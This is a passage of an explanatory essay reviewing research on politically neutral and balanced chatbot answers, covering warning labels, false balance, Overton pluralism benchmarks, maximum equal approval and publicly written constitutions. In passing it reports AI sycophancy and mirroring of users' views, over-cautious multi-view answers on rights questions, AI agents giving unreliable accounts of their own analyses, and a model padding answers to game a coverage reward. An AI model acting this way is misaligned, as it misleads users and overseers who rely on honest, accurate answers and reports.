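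DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that flattered people about real quarrels in their lives. They warned people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

| Study | Sample | Warning | Effect on persuasion |
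|---|---|---|---|
| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | Over 1,500 Americans | AI wrote this | None found |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 British adults, in three groups | AI wrote this | None found (13.1 points out of 100, against 12.6 with no label) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same experiment | AI wrote this, and here are its instructions | Halved, to 6.3 points |
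| Orchinik and Rand | 3,208 Americans | AI can be told to persuade | Cut by 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 Americans | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Cut by 28% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 people | It may agree with you when you're wrong | No reliable change |

The "AI-generated" label probably fails because people already know they are talking to a chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of people in every group knew this, including the group without a label. They did not know what the chatbot was trying to do. But when Orchinik and Rand also told people which side the chatbot would take, this worked no better than the general warning.

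Ibrahim and colleagues' warning made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, by 0.11 standard deviations, but it did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right. So people who say in a survey that they doubt a chatbot's objectivity may still be influenced by it. Flattery may be a special case, though, because it affects how people see themselves.

Warning people that a model is biased can also make its accurate answers less persuasive, whether or not the accusation is fair. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions under instructions to remain truthful. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view. Only 22% did so after the strongest message about bias, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. People who got this message also wrote more and argued more.

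### When balance misleads

Readers like balanced answers, but they can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) reports experiments in which people saw a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Compared with people who saw only the count, these readers thought the experts agreed less, and they distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

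The readers could see the numbers, so they could have ignored the two comments when judging how much the experts agreed. Perhaps an argument between two people is easier to remember than a count. So if 95 of 100 toxicologists hold one view, a chatbot that gives each side a paragraph may mislead its user even if it also reports the count.

Later experiments found similar effects for climate change. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation*, found that an article giving contrarians and climate scientists equal voice lowered readers' estimates of the scientific consensus. Explaining the misleading technique beforehand, or stating the consensus, prevented this. Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, also found that a statement about the weight of the evidence helped. Such a statement may help more than Koehler's counts did because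 readers don't have to interpret the numbers themselves.

These experiments used short written reports, whereas a chatbot's user can ask how many experts are on each side. But a developer who relied on readers' ratings of slant could easily make false balance worse. An instruction to be neutral improved answers about the death penalty, but it might also lead a model to present two sides of a question that the evidence has largely settled. Hall gives an extreme example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide.

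### When scientists state their values

Some philosophers want scientists to disclose their values to address the new demarcation problem. In *Values in Environmental Research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues tested how the public reacts to such disclosures. Americans read about an imaginary scientist who studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In some versions the scientist stated a priority, either protecting public health or promoting economic growth, and in others mentioned no values.

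The researchers found preliminary evidence that admitting to values can make a scientist less credible. How much credibility the scientist lost depended on whether the reader shared those values, whether the conclusion went against those values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy or only assessing the evidence. For instance, a scientist who favours economic growth and still reports that a chemical is harmful is harder to accuse of wishful thinking.

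In *Values Disclosures and Trust in Science* (2022), Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated an earlier experiment. Participants trusted a scientist who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first. The effect of disclosure on trust therefore depends on which value the scientist discloses.

Suppose a chatbot began its answer about glyphosate by saying that it gives more weight to avoiding illness than to farmers' costs. The experiments with scientists suggest that some readers would trust it less, and that a chatbot with the opposite priority might lose more trust. A company that expects this has a reason to keep quiet about its model's values, or to disclose only the popular ones.

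The chatbot experiments are only roughly comparable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a plan to persuade, which is different from a value that affects how a model weighs evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was an outside accusation of bias, not a statement by the company or its chatbot. If the company or chatbot openly admitted such a value, the admission might seem more honest than that disclosure or warning, or it might just give readers a reason to dismiss answers they dislike.

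Trust is also the wrong measure of whether disclosure works, because readers ought to trust a conclusion less if a scientist's values have distorted it. Douglas wanted disclosure to help people see why experts disagree. An experimenter could test whether it does by asking readers what a scientist with different priorities would have concluded from the same data. With a chatbot, someone would also have to check that the stated values are the ones that affect its answers, because AI agents gave unreliable accounts of their own analyses.

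## Designs for balanced answers and how they have been tested

Fisher and colleagues argue that perfect political neutrality is impossible, but they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's behavior over many answers, and one to all the AI systems people can choose from. The table applies them, in that order, to the town's vote on closing its high street to cars.

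| Technique | What residents get | Closest sense of neutrality | Value choice it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot won't discuss the vote | Treatment, if it refuses both sides | Which topics to refuse |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the date of the vote | Treatment | Which facts are harmless |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Treatment | Which views are reasonable |
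| Labelled bias | It takes a side and admits it | None, since it relies on disclosure | What counts as bias |
| Uniform treatment | Everyone gets the same kind of answer | Treatment | Which users and topics are alike |
| Mirroring the user | It leans the way the resident already leans | Treatment of users, but not of views | Which views it won't mirror |
| System-level disclosure | The company publishes the model's leanings | None, since it relies on disclosure | Which zero point to measure from |
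| A diversity of models | Rival chatbots lean different ways | Effect, if people use them evenly | Which leanings to encourage |

Fisher and colleagues used their own judgment, rather than measurements, to rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. No technique does well on all five. Uniform treatment comes closest and fails only on control, because it ignores what a particular user wants.

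Even cautious techniques can produce biased answers. A chatbot that refuses to criticise one party's candidate but criticises the other's is biased overall, even if each refusal looks neutral. Avoiding a question can also mislead. Someone who asks how much of the budget should go to schools, and is told that the current share is 30%, may take that figure as a recommendation.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, which an audit in English alone would miss. The researchers used mirrored prompts, as Anthropic did, and measured whether models refused or hedged more on one side than the other.

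Mirroring users' views keeps them happy, but they may never hear an opposing argument. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects to tests that look only at a model's answers as a whole, because those answers may include every view even if each user sees only their own. Models seem to do some mirroring without instructions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split people's free-form responses into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, which fits the small drift towards users' own parties in the Princeton audit.

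Models with different political leanings could together provide opposing arguments, as newspapers with different politics do. This works only if people know how each model leans and consult more than one. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a model's leanings, for example into economic and social ones, with separate labels for different countries.

### The test of early 2025

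Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the four single-answer techniques models were using in early 2025. They first decided what type of response each set of questions deserved, then counted how often each model gave it. GPT-4o matched their choices most often:

| Questions | Response the researchers wanted | How often GPT-4o gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 on how to vote, from official websites | A direct answer | 88.6% |
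| 48 on rights in the UN's Universal Declaration | A direct answer | 64.6% |
| 30 harmful political requests | Refusal | 100% |
| 150 on political opinions, each in 20 wordings | All reasonable views | 99.3% |
| 17 conspiracy theories, raised in good faith | All reasonable views | 82.4% |

The 99.3% figure means GPT-4o nearly always gave the type of answer the researchers had chosen. It doesn't show that GPT-4o picked the right views or described them fairly.

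Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of the questions about rights, which the researchers treated as excessive caution. Their judgment seems right for slavery, but less obviously so for paid holidays, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also lists as a right.

GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set, with an agreement rate of 75%. Developers have since replaced all four main models, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much models could differ at the time. DeepSeek's R1 answered 83% of the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused them all.

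### Covering every reasonable view

Reasonable pluralism has attracted a good deal of later research, usually under the name *Overton pluralism*, which means answering a contested question with the whole range of views judged reasonable. In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, adapted the term for language models using two definitions:

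- A *correct* answer is one that people can verify conclusively, or that an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would accept.
- A *reasonable* answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that a significant part of the population would accept.

A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer. This design supports neutrality of treatment, but it still requires a value judgment about which answers are reasonable.

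Because the second definition uses "or", a falsehood can count as reasonable if many people believe it, even when researchers have verified the opposite. Sorensen and colleagues let developers add further restrictions, and they warn that a badly defined window may produce false balance. They suggest that the model state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted that the models of the time struggled with this.

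Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used a survey to find the window. They gave 1,208 Americans three questions each, from a pool of 60. People wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The score for a question is

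coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints.

There were six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represents the 61% of people who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position, but none of the other four groups, has a coverage of 2/6, or about 0.33. If we weight each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, the same answer scores 0.66. Choosing between the two scores is another value judgment, because the unweighted score counts a view held by 5% of people as much as the majority's, and the weighted score lets a model do well while ignoring most minority views.

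The models' unweighted average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even combined, all eight models' answers covered only 69% of the viewpoints.

Models with higher coverage also tended to seem less neutral to the raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study (a correlation of −0.41). Only seven models appeared in both studies, so this could easily be chance. But a bland answer could plausibly seem neutral partly because it leaves out views that would annoy someone.

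A model can also mention all the right topics without expressing the views people hold about them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by people and by language models. When prompted to write as a range of people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' overall perspectives. For instance, a set of reviews might discuss a novel's plot and prose but omit the view that the prose makes up for a weak plot.

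There is still little evidence about whose views these answers cover. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only four met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism against real people's views, and none of those examined separate countries or subgroups. An answer that covers Americans' views in general may therefore leave out most of what, say, older Americans think.

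### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can directly reward a model for covering several views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) gave small models up to 1.5 points during training for covering the views on a reference list, up to 0.3 for keeping those views distinct and up to 0.2 for layout. Their best model scored 47.2 out of 100 for matching the list without being asked for several views, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 even when asked for them. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 0.441 to 0.428, on an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which was not used in training.

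When the researchers removed the reward for distinct views, the model's answers kept getting longer, because padding was an easy way to gain coverage. A weakness of the reference list is that ChatGPT wrote the views on it and people only reviewed them afterwards, so a model could do well by reproducing ChatGPT's guesses about what people believe.

### Maximum equal approval

Coverage tells a developer what to include, but not how to word it or how much space to give each view. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, would let people on each side judge the result. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he cites research in which language models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. He thinks everyone should get the same answer, and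 proposes *maximum equal approval* as a way to choose it. In the formal version by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the method works roughly like this:

1. Identify the sides in the dispute.
2. Write several answers and measure how many people on each side approve of each one.
3. Discard any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other.
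4. From those left, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides.

Economists call the answers that survive the third step the *Pareto frontier*. Suppose a survey about the high street gives these results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% | 120 | 40 |
| Second | 62% | 60% | 122 | 2 |
| Third | 30% | 30% | 60 | 0 |

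Equality alone would favour the third answer, which most people on both sides dislike. The first two answers have nearly equal totals, so a small survey error could reverse their order. The combined rule eliminates the third answer because the second does better with both sides. It keeps the first two because each does better with one side, then selects the second because the gap between the two sides is smaller.

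The rule can reject an answer over a small gap in approval. Given one answer at 75/65 and another at 64/66, it picks the second, even though approval is 11 points lower among supporters and only one point higher among opponents. A rule that maximised approval on the less satisfied side would pick the first. Stray and colleagues report that such alternatives gave similar results on their data.

Maximum equal approval is a form of neutral treatment, with the people on each side as judges. It doesn't guarantee neutral effects, and Stray thinks it shouldn't. A model trained to leave everyone's opinions unchanged would have to hide good arguments, or even lie.

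### Seven thousand people rate the answers

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, many of them angry or one-sided, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of five different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 Americans stated their positions on four of the issues and rated one answer on each.

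The table shows average approval, where 0 means strong disagreement with "I approve of this AI response" and 1 means strong agreement. The last column shows how often each answer won under the rule.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT's normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini's normal answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
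| Claude's normal answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok's normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama's normal answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's normal answers were a milder version of the third answer in the high street example. The two sides approved of them about equally, but both preferred the balanced answers.

On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. One participant disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought vouchers were simply wrong and there was no other side to present.

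These results cover single answers, not conversations. Stray's original plan, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), included factual questions and questions that mix facts with values, but the published test covers only disputes about values. Stray and colleagues expect the rule to encourage accuracy, since each side will object to the other's errors, but they haven't tested this.

### Who counts as a side

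Stray and colleagues defined the sides on each issue by people's answers to one survey question, instead of by party. That was a good choice, because opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, had little to do with whether someone was liberal or conservative. But the sides still depended on which question the researchers chose.

Suppose 5% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents of closing the high street can't walk far. An answer that ignores them loses at most five percentage points on each side, so the gap between the sides stays the same and the rule barely penalizes the answer. If the researchers counted these residents as a third side, the same answer would score badly.

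Stray would include any group whose position is widely held or affects many people. He admits that choosing the groups is perhaps the hardest part of the design, and that surveys may only be able to handle three to five. Someone could also abuse the rule by flooding the internet with a fringe opinion to make it look popular enough to count.

### Rules written by the public

In all these designs, a company or a research team still makes the final choices. Many companies write these choices down in a constitution or a similar document, and LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, notes that no democratic process produced these documents. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried asking the public, in a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

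A sample of 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

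An idea that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would have scored 0.72, narrowly missing the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers kept the top 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, so the cut-off wasn't chosen on principle.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's rules and the other Anthropic's. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. The models did equally well at mathematics and language, and the one with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine measures, including disability. The researchers had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

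*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives each group something close to a veto, so neither can simply outvote the other. But this protects only the groups the software finds, not a small minority spread across both groups or people outside the United States.

Rules drawn from the public can support neutrality of aim, because the company gives up some of its power to favour a side. But someone still has to decide which public to ask, and that is a value choice. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes training a model on ratings from a panel chosen to match the US adult population. The version with the strictest match ranked highest when GPT-5.2 judged the answers against Huang and colleagues' public constitution. The test is a little circular, because that constitution also came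 from a representative sample of Americans.

A vote also doesn't meet Longino's standards for a community that takes criticism. Huang and colleagues gave participants a venue and an equal say, but Longino thinks influence should depend on the merits of an argument. Participants also didn't have to answer objections and had no way to complain about the finished model.

OpenAI's consultation did a little better on uptake, Longino's requirement that criticism should change people's views. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result,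 but its own staff decided which proposals to accept and didn't check the final wording with the participants.

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process closer to Longino's norms. The public would keep drafting, testing and revising the rules, and would mark each one as settled, contested or underdetermined so that disagreements stay on record. The evidence so far comes from a simulation, in which the process held up when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three quarters of the body deliberating on the rules acted in good faith.

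### A contested question and a settled one

Balance is useful for some questions, such as the high street vote, and harmful for others, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because researchers have already established that vaccines do not cause it.

| Design | "Should we close the high street to cars?" | "Do vaccines cause autism?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Leaves voters without evidence about trade or asthma | Leaves a worried parent without a clear "no" |
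| Mirroring the user | Tells each side that it is right | Tells a parent who fears vaccines that the fear is justified |
| Overton pluralism | Sets out the case for closing the street, keeping it open, or closing it on Saturdays | Says "no" only if the developer treats the question as settled |
| Maximum equal approval | Picks an account that both sides find fair | May pick an answer that leaves the question open |

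Mirroring fails on both questions, and so does refusal, though refusal at least tells nobody anything false. The other two designs work well for the high street because much of that dispute is about what residents want from their town. They can go wrong on vaccines. Suppose researchers treat people who do and don't blame vaccines for autism as two sides, and get these approval rates:

| Answer | People who don't blame vaccines | People who do |
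|---|---|---|
| A plain "no" | 90% | 15% |
| "No", with a sympathetic account of why people worry | 85% | 35% |
| Equal space for both sides, with no conclusion | 50% | 48% |

None of the three answers does better than another with both sides, so all survive the third step. The rule then picks the last answer because its gap is only two points, even though that answer is falsely balanced and another is both accurate and kind.

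Stray and colleagues avoid this by limiting their definition to disputes about values. Stray's earlier article is less strict. He suggests giving someone who believes the earth is flat the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth will be more convincing. The experiments on false balance give some reason to doubt that they will be, unless the answer also makes clear where the evidence points.

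Sorensen and colleagues' remedy could help if the model states how certain each answer is. Stating only how many people support each one would not be enough, since a false belief can be popular.

The model trained on the public's rules handled some settled questions well. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists are sure it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer. But the model trained on the public's rules declined to answer political survey questions more often than the other model. Huang and colleagues think both behaviors come from the public's emphasis on objectivity.

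The high street vote is harder to classify because it involves both a factual question about asthma and a choice about what the town is for. A model that treated the whole subject as political might withhold the medical evidence, while one that treated it as purely factual might present closing the street as the scientific answer.
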